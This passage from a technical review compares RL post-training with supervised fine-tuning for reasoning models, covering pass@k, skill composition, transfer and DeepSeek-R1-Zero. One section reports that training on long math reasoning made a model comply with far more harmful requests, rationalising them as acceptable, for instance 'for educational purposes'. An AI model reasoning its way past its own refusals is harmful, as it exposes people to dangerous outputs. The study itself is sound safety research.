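*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar difference with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. On the hardest test, the model scored 10.5% after SFT on composite problems and 36.9% after SFT on the separate skills followed by RL on composite problems.

*Composition-RL* (2026) tested the idea on ordinary mathematics by linking pairs of problems so that the answer to the first became an input to the second. After RL on these pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model had 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after RL on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78.4% and 58.5%.

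*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) uses a task in which the model rewrites strings of symbols by fixed rules and a program can check every rewrite. The RL-trained model solved problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with far more attempts. Rejection sampling improved early and then levelled off because it produced many invalid shortcuts, while RL concentrated on valid steps that the model could reuse.

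Other experiments found limits to how well RL-trained models combine skills. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models separately on each skill in a pair of mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill but mostly failed on problems that needed both. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown and represented each solution as a tree of arithmetic operations. The RL-trained model generalised to tree shapes that were not in its training data, but it remained unreliable on some lopsided trees, a weakness that pass@k does not reveal.

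In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) used arithmetic modulo 11 with scrambled labels for the numbers, so that a 1.5-billion-parameter model could not rely on familiar sums. Half the problems gave a starting number and a list of operations and asked for the result, which suits working forwards. The other half gave the result and asked for the starting number, which suits working backwards. The SFT solutions to problems of two to five steps used either one strategy throughout or a random mixture of both. The table gives accuracy on problems of six to nine steps.

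| Strategies in the SFT solutions | After SFT | After RL on 2–5 steps | After RL on 6–9 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forwards only | 57.0% | 48.0% | 58.3% |
| Backwards only | 24.5% | 18.4% | 50.8% |
| Both | 47.0% | 60.0% | 95.7% |

During RL, a model that could already use both strategies quickly learned which one to use for each kind of problem, but a model that could use only one never learned the other. RL could still improve the model's use of that one strategy if the training problems were harder than those in SFT. The accuracy of the model that could only work backwards rose from 38.9% to 96.0% on problems that suited that strategy, but stayed at about 12% on the other kind.

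Krishnamurthy and colleagues then tried chains of several problems. RL extended the model's ability from two-part chains to chains of three to five parts, but only if the SFT data contained some two-part chains. Without them, RL brought no improvement, even though the model could solve each part. They note that this is in tension with the results of Yuan, Chen and colleagues. One possible reason is that Krishnamurthy and colleagues' model almost never linked two parts correctly at the start of RL, which would have left little to reinforce.

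Longer training may also matter. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) as work in which new reasoning abilities appear to emerge from continued RL on challenging problems. But pass@256 fell over Yue and colleagues' 450 updates, so more updates alone are probably not enough.

### Coverage and difficulty

In a controlled study published in December 2025, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue offered a way to reconcile the two camps. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of synthetic word problems that needed 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then ran GRPO on 200,000 samples from one of four difficulty ranges and tested the models on problems of up to 20 operations. They counted a solution as correct only if every step and the answer were right,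 so lucky guesses cannot explain the results.

- On problems of 2 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whatever the difficulty of its training problems. The pretrained model could already solve nearly all of these within 128 attempts.
- On problems of 11 to 20 operations, RL raised pass@128 if it trained on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the pretrained model sometimes solved. The largest gain was 42 points.
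- Gains vanished when the RL problems were too easy or too hard.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue call the useful range the model's "edge of competence". They point out that researchers who found no gain at large $k$ mostly tested standard mathematics and programming, which pretraining covers well, while those who found large gains used synthetic tasks that pretraining hardly covers.

This explains Yue and colleagues' results on MATH, where the base model solved 96.2% of problems within 256 attempts and so had little room to improve. It explains their Omni-MATH results less well, since the base model left almost a third of those problems unsolved. Perhaps most of the unsolved problems were so hard that no attempts succeeded, but the experiment does not show this.

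Pretraining also had to supply the basic skills. In another experiment, the models saw long problems during pretraining in one setting, such as animals in a zoo, but only two-operation problems in a second setting. RL then trained them on both. If the second setting made up 0.1% of the pretraining data or less, RL did not transfer the longer reasoning to it. With 1%, the models could solve even 20-operation problems in that setting.

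These models gained new abilities by the sampling definition. By the other definition, the answer depends on whether a chain of 15 familiar operations counts as a new combination or just a longer one. The models were tiny and had trained only on these word problems, so the exact thresholds should not carry over to large models. The pattern still fits the rest of the evidence, because GRPO learns only from problems that the model solves in some attempts and fails in others.

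### What RL changes token by token

Another approach is to compare a base model with its RL-trained version to find which of the RL model's choices account for the gain in accuracy. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen3-4B-Base on 120 AIME problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens per response. RL had raised accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%.

Their method runs both models on the same text. At each position, it compares the token that each model considers most likely:

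1. If both prefer the same token, the next token is a random draw from the base model.
2. If they differ, the next token is the RL model's preferred one.

With only about 4% of tokens coming from the RL model, accuracy reached 18.4%, capturing 90.5% of the gain (95% confidence interval: 77% to 109%). On the easier MATH problems, the share of the gain captured was between 86% and 107% for three pairs of models.

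The team then tried to get the same gain with less help. The table gives results on the AIME problems with 16 attempts each.

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, using the base model's own preferred token wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| RL model's preferred token wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
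| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, forced to write "Wait" at set points | 4.5% | 20.8% |

The RL model usually begins with "Alright", and this one word recovered 35% of the gain. The word has hardly any mathematical content, so it presumably prompts the base model to use a more careful style it had already learned. But the later replacements added another 5.2 points, more than the opening did.

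Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule made results worse, although the RL model uses the word almost six times per response. In a sample of successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, words like "Wait" made up only 2.6% of the replacements, while three-quarters were ordinary changes of wording. The RL model seems to have learned when a check is useful, which a simple rule does not capture.

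Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tested whether RL merely sharpens the base model's distribution. They used power sampling, which draws whole responses in proportion to $\pi(y\mid x)^4$, so a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. This recovered 18% to 27% of the RL gain on MATH problems and none of it on AIME. Exact power sampling takes too much compute, so they used an approximation, which also made more responses end in repetition or without an answer. A better approximation or a higher token limit might recover more of the gain, but sharpening alone does not seem to fully explain the effect of RL.

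The experiment shows that the useful changes are sparse, but not that they are small or that the base model could already do nearly everything. The base model wrote 96% of the text, but the remaining 4% of a response that averages 6,217 tokens is about 250 tokens, and each one changes everything that follows. The mixed responses were also almost twice as long as the base model's own, and the RL model had to process every position to determine where to intervene.

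With more attempts, the mixture of the two models did better than either alone.

| Model | Method | pass@1 | pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | Base | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| | RL | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| | Mixture | 19.0% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Base | 19.8% | 68.3% |
| | RL | 28.3% | 66.8% |
| | Mixture | 27.2% | 72.5% |

The lead over the 4-billion-parameter base model could be due to chance, but the lead over the RL model probably isn't. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response gave only 61.5%. The RL model's good decisions can therefore be kept without its full loss of variety, and its pass@256 understates what it has learned.

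### What changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied a model's internal activity, the numbers it computes between input and output. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes this activity at any moment as a combination of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Many features correspond to something recognisable, such as paragraph breaks. They trained a single dictionary on activity from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model at 13 points before and during RL, so they could follow each feature through training.

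Most of the change was in about ten features close to the model's output. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, mathematical formatting and the starts of new steps. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem grew weaker.

The team then graded answers in two ways. Strict grading required the answer to be inside a special marker or box, as the reward did, and lenient grading accepted a correct answer in any format.

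| Model | Strict | Lenient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% |
| Before RL, with the growing features strengthened by hand | 19.2% | 33.3% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% |
| After 2,000 further updates | 40.8% | 40.8% |

In the short training run, RL mostly taught the model to format its answers properly, and strengthening a few features had the same effect. With longer training, the model also got better at mathematics. Part of the large gains reported from brief RL runs on small models may therefore come from better formatting. In another comparison, a few worked examples in the prompt raised a base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% it reached with RL. On MATH, the examples raised accuracy only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RL raised it to 61.4%.

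Du and colleagues also took 29 GSM8K problems that a Qwen math model of the same size answered incorrectly before RL and correctly after it, and sampled the base model again on each one.

| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Solved at least once | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts, so RL gave it no new abilities here by the sampling definition. But these were grade-school problems that it solved almost a quarter of the time, and they had counted as wrong only because its single most likely response was wrong. A test for new abilities would have to start with problems that the base model fails in hundreds of attempts.

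Some effects of RL were harder to reproduce by manually changing the base model. Removing a small set of features involved in arithmetic cut the RL model's lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. Adding them to the base model raised accuracy by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from RL. These features stayed active throughout a solution in the RL model but faded in the base model.

### Does reliability count as learning?

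Someone with a verifier and plenty of computing power may not care much whether a model succeeds once in 64 attempts or every time, but most people ask a question once and cannot check the answer. Taking a majority vote among many attempts sometimes makes the base model at least as accurate as a single attempt by the RL model. In Kim and colleagues' tests on MATH problems, a vote among 256 attempts by the 3-billion-parameter base model was right 76.5% of the time, above the RL model's 63.6% on a single attempt. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the vote was right 72.0% of the time, below the RL model's 74.2%. That base model found the right answer at least once on 97.2% of problems, but the vote often failed to select it.

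Performing each step more reliably can also give a model a new ability to complete longer tasks, as in the 40-step example. Further training can build on these gains, because a more reliable model sometimes solves problems that used to be out of reach. Zhang, Neubig and Yue suggest periodically remeasuring how difficult problems are for the model and adjusting the training problems as it improves.

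So a model does seem to learn something when a rare success becomes a dependable one, just as a pianist has learned something when she can reliably play a piece she once got through by luck. The objection still matters for premise 4, because making rare successes reliable is different from discovering solutions that the base model would never have found. The evidence for discovery comes mainly from synthetic tasks and small models. The strongest evidence against it comes from models of at most 32 billion parameters, usually after short training runs, so it doesn't establish what much larger RL runs do.

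### Learning from a stronger teacher

SFT can do better than RL at large $k$. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, and the distilled model scored clearly higher at every number of attempts. Kim and colleagues found that distillation raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 56.7% to 70.0%. The base model still scored lower than that when given twice as many attempts, 512.

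They suspected that the teacher had supplied new knowledge as well as a better way of reasoning. To separate the two, they trained another copy of the base model on a different strong model's solutions, using only problems it had solved at least once in 256 attempts before training. The trained copy's accuracy on MATH problems rose from 60% to 68%, but at large $k$ the base model caught up, just as it does with RL. Of the 18 problems that the base model had solved one to four times, the trained copy never solved seven.

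Kim and colleagues conclude that distillation extends what a model can solve only when it adds new knowledge. This is plausible, but DeepSeek's dataset had about 800,000 solutions, while Kim and colleagues' had at most 30,000, so the amount and variety of training data could explain some of the difference in results.

Comparing RL with distillation has been called "apples-to-oranges", because a teacher adds outside information, while RL uses only the model's own attempts and a check on the answers. If a small model has a much stronger teacher, SFT is probably the better way to teach it to solve new problems. The developers of the strongest models have no such teacher, and DeepSeek-R1 acquired much of its reasoning through RL.

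## Performance on unfamiliar tasks

Part of the last premise in the argument for RL is that a model trained with outcome rewards does better on tasks that differ from its training problems than a model trained to imitate fixed solutions. The slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes" expresses the same claim, but "generalizes" can mean at least three things.

In the card game 24, a player combines the numbers on four cards by arithmetic to make 24. A model trained on this game could be tested on a changed rule (a jack counts as 11 instead of 10), a harder instance (five cards instead of four) or another subject, such as chemistry. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another, and researchers who disagree about whether reinforcement learning generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning have often used different tests.

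### The experiment behind the slogan

The slogan comes from the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, which mostly tested models on changed rules. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which accepts text and images, on a card game and a navigation task. In the card game, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the navigation task, the model followed written directions through real city streets. It gave its moves as compass directions during training ("northeast") and had to give relative ones in the test ("slightly left"). The prompt always stated the current rule.

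The team trained copies of the same model with either RL or further SFT, using equal computing power for each. The table gives scores under the changed rules. The card game score is the share of hands solved, and the navigation score is the share of individual steps that were correct.

| Task | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
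| Card game, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

Every score rose after RL and fell after SFT. In navigation, RL raised the share of correct steps from 80.8% to 91.8%, which makes a larger difference over a whole route because a route takes many steps. If errors were independent, the chance of completing a ten-step route would rise from about 12% to about 43%. After SFT, the model got 1.3% of steps right, which is worse than random guessing among a handful of commands, so it was presumably still answering with compass directions.

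RL also raised scores, and SFT lowered them, when the appearance of the tasks changed. After training on black cards, RL raised the score on red cards from 23.6% to 41.2%, while SFT lowered it to 13.7%. After training on routes in New York, RL raised the score on routes in other cities from 16.7% to 77.8%, while SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

The starting model had already been through SFT, which limits what we can conclude from these results. The experiment compares a little SFT followed by RL with a lot of SFT alone. When Chu and colleagues ran RL on the original Llama model in the text card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses from which the verifier could not extract an answer. RL also failed when it started from a model that had been through too much SFT.

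The other is that the verifier gave the model written feedback on what was wrong with an answer, as well as a reward, and the model could then try again. With up to ten rounds of this, RL raised the card-game score under the new rule by 6.0 points. With a single round and the same computing power, the gain was 0.5 points, so outcome rewards alone produced hardly any transfer in the card game.

### Fixed prompts and missing reasoning

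Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, studied why SFT fails when the rules change, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, the training prompts named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right", and the test prompts renamed them, for instance as 1 to 4. As in the original study, SFT models did well under the training rule but scored almost zero under most new ones.

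They then gave the models the new names but had the scoring program accept only the old ones. An SFT model from the Qwen family scored 93%, and one from the Llama family scored 90%. The models could still solve the puzzles but ignored the part of the prompt that had never changed during training.

This is expected from the SFT loss, because when every training prompt states the same rule, a model that ignores the rule can reach the same loss as one that reads it. The reward in RL gives no direct incentive to read the rule either, so RL more likely does better because it changes the model less and preserves more of its existing ability to follow instructions. Lin and colleagues found some support for this, since penalising SFT for moving away from the starting model also helped with new rules, though less than changing the data did.

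They varied the prompts so that the names of the moves and the values of the face cards differed from one example to the next. They also added written reasoning to the solutions, which had previously contained only answers. The table gives success rates for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Training | Sokoban, moves renamed 1–4 | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Face cards worth 5 | Face cards worth 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
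| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SFT on answers | 0% | 19% | 23% | 6% | 0% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 89% | 9% | 71% | 7% | 1% |
| SFT with reasoning | 80% | 28% | 90% | 86% | 26% |
| SFT with reasoning, varied prompts | 98% | 40% | 93% | 89% | 29% |
| Brief SFT with reasoning, then RL | 69% | 10% | 80% | 80% | 22% |

Varied prompts fixed most failures on changed rules but did not help on harder instances. The column for 11, 12 and 13 is the most interesting because it tests the rule change that Chu and colleagues used. Varied prompts hardly helped there, while written reasoning raised the score from 6% to 86%. No number above 10 appears in the training hands, so this test combines a new rule with unfamiliar arithmetic. A model that answers in one step has probably learned which formulas go with familiar numbers, whereas a model that writes out its attempts can check new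 sums as it goes.

Calling SFT's result with varied prompts generalization to a changed rule slightly overstates it, because training now includes many rule changes. RL achieved most of the same performance after training on one fixed rule. On the strangest renaming, which replaced the moves with arbitrary symbols, RL scored 55% and SFT with reasoning scored 22%, but varied prompts then raised SFT to 100%.

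The RL runs were not especially strong, however. With RL, the Llama model solved only 43% of Sokoban puzzles even under the training rule. But on five-card hands, the same model did better with RL (37%) than with any kind of SFT (at most 23%). Lin and colleagues also picked each run's best checkpoint by average test score, so the reported scores would not show any later collapse.

### From mathematics to other subjects

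Card games and box puzzles are narrow tasks, and developers care more about whether training on mathematics helps with science or programming. Huan and colleagues studied this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025). According to Lin and colleagues' summary, models trained with RL on mathematics improved at other kinds of reasoning and also at tasks that need little reasoning. SFT models often got worse at tasks that need little reasoning.

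Ren and colleagues reproduced the weak transfer of SFT but found that it depended on when training stopped. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long solutions by Qwen3-32B, a larger model that reasons at length before answering. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics, only slightly better at programming and science, and worse at following instructions. They then ran eight passes, or 640 updates, and tested the model along the way.

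| Test | Before | After 20 updates | After 640 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 37.5% | 14.8% | 55.1% |
| Science (GPQA-Diamond) | 41.8% | 28.3% | 63.3% |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 61.8% | 37.8% | 74.4% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 64.2% | 36.1% | 68.9% |

All four scores fell sharply and then rose above their starting points, although the training data contained only mathematics. The scores seem to have fallen because the model copied the length of the training solutions before it learned to use that length well. On the programming problems, the average response grew from 765 tokens to about 22,000 after 40 updates and then shrank to 12,500. Some of the drop may instead come from responses that reached the limit of 32,768 tokens without an answer.

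Anyone who stops after one pass will therefore underestimate SFT. Repetition also helped more than fresh examples when the number of updates was small. With 640 updates of 32 examples each, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science questions, compared with 46.8% for one pass through 20,000. Scores fell broadly only when the team combined 16 passes with a high learning rate that never decreased.

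The content of the solutions made an equally large difference. The next table compares four datasets of the same size, again with Qwen3-14B-Base. The first three contain the same mathematics problems.

| Training solutions | Programming | Following instructions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37.5% | 64.2% |
| Long reasoning, then a worked summary | 55.1% | 68.9% |
| The worked summary only | 40.3% | 71.7% |
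| Short solutions written by people | 20.4% | 52.8% |
| Long reasoning about the Countdown game | 43.8% | 61.3% |

The solutions written by people often skip steps, and training on them made the model worse at both tasks. Ren and colleagues note that earlier studies of SFT commonly used this dataset, so part of SFT's bad reputation may come from poor solutions. More surprisingly, training on Countdown solutions made the model better at programming. The game needs only basic arithmetic, but its long solutions include many failed combinations and fresh starts. Gandhi and colleagues similarly found that a model learned more from records of a search than from the shortest solutions, but here the benefit extended to other subjects.

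Small models benefited much less. On the programming test, the same training raised a 4-billion-parameter model from 20.6% to 24.4% and lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter model from 9.1% to 7.0%. The smallest model was still writing responses of about 29,000 tokens on average at the end, close to the limit, apparently without having learned to use the extra length. The largest trained model's clearest advantage over the smallest in predicting the training solutions was on words like "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait", which mark a change of direction in the reasoning. Size is not the only factor, since a 20-billion-parameter model from another family, which started out weaker at mathematics, improved little at mathematics from the Countdown data.

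Ren and colleagues also ran GRPO on the same mathematics problems for the same number of updates. SFT did better on programming (55.1% against 44.0%) and science (63.3% against 51.2%), while the results on instruction following depended on how GRPO rewarded the answer format. They rightly do not conclude that SFT is better in general, since the two runs used different amounts of computing power and only the SFT model had a stronger teacher.

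### Matching the amount of data

Hou and colleagues made a more even comparison. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem, and tested it on 12 sets of questions outside mathematics, from planning to health care. The average score rose from 33.8 to 43.8. They then ran SFT on the same base model with solutions to the same problems, using either Qwen3-14B or the RL-trained copy of the base model as the source. The amount of SFT data matched the RL run in one of four ways:

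- **Problems:** one correct solution to each problem that the source could solve, or about 15,000 examples.
- **Solvable problems:** one correct solution to each problem that the base model solved at least once during RL, or about 10,000.
- **Correct attempts:** as many correct solutions per problem as the RL run produced, or about 39,000.
- **All attempts:** the same 39,000 plus about 98,000 wrong attempts, for a total of 138,000.

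SFT scored almost as high as RL on the 12 tests when the number of correct attempts was the same for both. The table gives average scores for the smallest and largest amounts of data that included every source.

| Source of the solutions | About 15,000 examples | About 138,000 examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| RL-trained copy of the base model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| Best mixture of the two | 40.1 | 44.4 |

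With enough data, SFT matched RL's score of 43.8, and the best mixture, which took 90% of its solutions from the RL-trained copy, scored 0.6 points higher. That lead is no larger than the standard error of the difference, and the team trained each model only once, so it is safer to say that the mixture did as well as RL than that it did better. On a second base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5.

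Imitating 98,000 wrong attempts helped, apparently because most of them contain mostly correct reasoning. SFT gives them no negative weight, so the model learns to reproduce their mistakes as well as their correct steps. Hou and colleagues had two language models grade a sample of these attempts, and the graders judged most of the reasoning to be correct in 82% to 91% of them. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong attempts with new correct ones also made no real difference (43.4 against 43.7).

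When Hou and colleagues trained for several passes on fewer attempts, with roughly the same total computation, transfer was worse, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. This seems to contradict Ren and colleagues' finding that repetition beats fresh examples. Both results might hold if repetition mainly helps a model learn an unfamiliar way of writing. Ren and colleagues' model had to learn to reason over thousands of tokens, whereas much of Hou and colleagues' data came from a close relative of the model being trained, so new attempts could add variety immediately.

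Hou and colleagues believe that this variety is what transfers. They had a language model label the mathematical methods in each attempt, and it identified 138, a few very common and most rare. Larger datasets covered more of the rare methods, and the trained models used those methods more often outside mathematics. When the researchers removed the rare methods from the training data, the number of correct MMLU-Pro responses that used a rare method fell from 108 to 40. This shows that the data influence which methods a model uses, but it doesn't show how much of the overall score depends on those methods.

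Their theorem applies the same idea to a one-layer transformer trained for a single gradient step. Each question has $K$ correct methods, but the SFT data mostly use one of them. The test questions are versions that only one particular method can solve. After RL, the error is at most of order $1/K^3$, whichever method is needed. After SFT, the error is equally small for methods that make up at least $1/\log K$ of the training solutions. For methods that make up $1/K$ or less, the model answers correctly at most half the time.

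The conditions favour SFT less than they may seem to. With 100 methods and natural logarithms, a method would need a share of about 22% to qualify for the guarantee, so at most four could qualify at once. The theorem's assumptions also favour RL, because the model starts with no preference among the methods and the reward treats them all alike. Real base models do have preferences, like the model in the earlier example with methods A, B and C, which began with a preference for B that RL strengthened.

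The format of the answers is a more practical worry. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so random guessing should score at least 10%. In Hou and colleagues' tests, the base model scored 9.2% and the model trained on 15,000 of Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%, while RL reached 45.7%. The 1.1% suggests that the scoring program could not read most of the answers. Ren and colleagues tested the same base model with a different procedure and got 34.8%. MMLU-Pro and a variant of it account for about 70% of the gap between RL and SFT on this dataset. Much of RL's apparent advantage in reasoning may therefore come from better answer formatting, as in the short training run that Du and colleagues examined. On a set of planning problems, however, SFT on one solution per problem from the RL-trained copy scored 58.0%, compared with 50.1% for RL.

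### Leaving out the hardest problems

Hou and colleagues' model transferred better when trained on the 10,000 problems that were solvable during RL than when trained on the 15,000 that included harder ones. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, attribute RL's whole advantage in transfer to selecting problems in this way. GRPO in effect skips problems that the model always fails, whereas SFT trains on their reference answers. Skipping these problems may protect the model's other abilities.

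One study used Qwen models that take images as input, mainly to name the object in a photograph or locate an object from a description. It sorted the training examples by whether the model got all, some or none of eight attempts right. After the 7-billion-parameter model trained only on examples it had always failed, its accuracy at naming objects rose 7 points on ordinary photographs but fell 14 points on drawings and other artistic images. Training on the examples it sometimes got right produced a similar gain on photographs and a slight improvement on the artistic images.

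The team then trained the same model on the full dataset with and without the hard examples. The scores are averages over four sets of unfamiliar images.

| Training | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| SFT on everything | 57.6% |
| GRPO on everything | 59.5% |
| SFT on examples the model sometimes got right | 60.4% |
| SFT on everything except the hard examples | 61.1% |

Hard examples made up only 13.5% of the object-naming data but had a large influence because they caused the largest updates. This is expected, since the SFT loss is steepest for answers to which the model assigns low probability. Some of these examples may also have had ambiguous labels.

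This is good evidence that selection matters, but most of it comes from tasks where the answers are one-word labels or object positions, with no reasoning to imitate. Lu and colleagues ran one experiment on reasoning, using school problems with solutions written by a larger model. SFT on all the solutions averaged 53.9% and GRPO averaged 53.1%, so RL had no advantage to explain. Selecting problems of medium difficulty still raised the SFT average to 55.3%.

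### Where the good solutions came from

In the three studies of text reasoning, the best SFT data came from models trained with RL. Lin and colleagues took their written reasoning from a Qwen3-8B model trained with RL on the same game. Hou and colleagues' best mixture came mostly from a copy of the base model trained with RL on the same problems. Ren and colleagues used Qwen3-32B, which was trained partly with RL, and got similar results with solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

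Both sides of the dispute are partly right. "SFT memorizes" is wrong as a claim about the SFT loss, because models trained with the same loss failed with one dataset and transferred widely with another. But these experiments do not show that SFT could have achieved this transfer without RL, because the useful solutions used for SFT came from RL, as in Wei and Kim's third result.

Some of the replies do not depend on RL. A search program wrote the Sokoban answers used to train models to read renamed moves, and Lu and colleagues' image labels came from public datasets. These results cover changed rules and unfamiliar images, but not the transfer of reasoning to other subjects.

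Settling the matter for reasoning would require repeating Hou and colleagues' largest run with 138,000 attempts from the base model before any RL. If SFT on those attempts transferred equally well, the amount and familiarity of the data would be enough to explain the transfer. Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that SFT would not transfer as well, since their base model learned far less from its own correct solutions than from those of its RL-trained version. But they used few solutions per problem and did not test other subjects in that comparison.

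### The safety cost of long reasoning

Ren and colleagues also found that mathematical training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. They gave Qwen3-14B-Base 300 such requests before and after SFT, and another language model rated each response from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The middle column of the table gives the share of responses with the top rating. The last column gives the share in which the model answered after reasoning that this was acceptable, for example because the request was "for educational purposes".

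| Training | Fully harmful responses | Responses with self-justification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20.0% | 6.3% |
| Mathematics, worked summaries only | 23.3% | 31.0% |
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The two training sets contained the same problems and final solutions, so the long reasoning must account for most of the damage. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned to keep looking for ways around obstacles, including its own tendency to refuse. During training on long reasoning, the rate of self-justification rose and fell almost exactly with the rate of harmful responses.

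The explanation is plausible, but it rests on a crude measure. A program counted a response as self-justifying if its reasoning contained more than two phrases from a fixed list, and longer reasoning is more likely to contain them. Training on summaries alone made self-justifying responses five times as common but had little effect on harmful responses, so the phrases do not cause harmful responses by themselves.

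The starting model had not had safety training either, so adding some afterwards might recover part of the loss. Ren and colleagues did not report the same test for their GRPO models, so it is unclear whether the loss comes from SFT or from long reasoning, however a model learns it.

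## Accuracy and cost on reasoning benchmarks

Another part of Premise 5 is that RL makes a model more accurate on the kind of problem it trains on. Much of the confidence in this claim dates from January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1-Zero. But *DeepSeek-R1*, the paper that describes that model, also reports an experiment in which SFT beat RL by a wide margin.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and skipped the SFT stage. A short prompt template required the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and GRPO compared the attempts at each question. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and following the format. DeepSeek scored both with simple rules because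 it had seen models exploit neural reward models during long training runs.

Training ran for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, above the human contestants' average, and a majority vote among 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

Responses grew longer throughout training, although the reward did not depend on length. The model increasingly checked its work, revisited earlier steps and tried other approaches. DeepSeek counted words like "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The spike may be related to the length limit, which DeepSeek doubled to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Accuracy and response length both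 jumped at that point.

R1-Zero's responses were hard to read, and it sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. It also followed instructions less reliably than DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scoring 46.6% on IFEval compared with 86.1%.

DeepSeek skipped SFT partly because written solutions often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that imitates them sees few examples of either. R1-Zero learned to do both without an SFT stage, but that doesn't show that SFT would have prevented it. Models can also learn checking from solutions that include it, as happened with the Countdown search records.

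### How much self-checking the base model already had

RL may have made self-checking more frequent and more useful rather than created it. DeepSeek's pretraining data came from ordinary web pages and e-books, but some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The data also included a lot of mathematics and code, and DeepSeek concludes that the base model had seen a significant volume of reasoning traces. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found self-checking in the base model's responses before any RL.

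To address this, DeepSeek ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, a month before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. The table compares the result with the public instruction-tuned version of the same model.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after about 10,000 RL updates | 22.3% | 18.1% |

This makes it unlikely that RL depends on text copied from o1. It doesn't rule out that the base model had learned self-correction from forum posts and discussions, where people often notice their own mistakes. Higher accuracy also doesn't prove that a model checks itself more, since Kim and colleagues' small model improved with RL while using fewer self-checking phrases.

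### Distillation against RL at 32 billion parameters

RL worked less well on small models. In DeepSeek's early experiments, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters made no meaningful progress on AIME, and they tended to repeat themselves as their responses grew longer. (The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model above did improve, perhaps because its pretraining had concentrated on mathematics.)

DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model does better with RL or with SFT on a stronger model's solutions. Both runs started from Qwen2.5-32B. The RL run took more than 10,000 updates on mathematics, programming and science problems. The SFT run used about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning solutions produced during the development of R1. The table also includes QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team.

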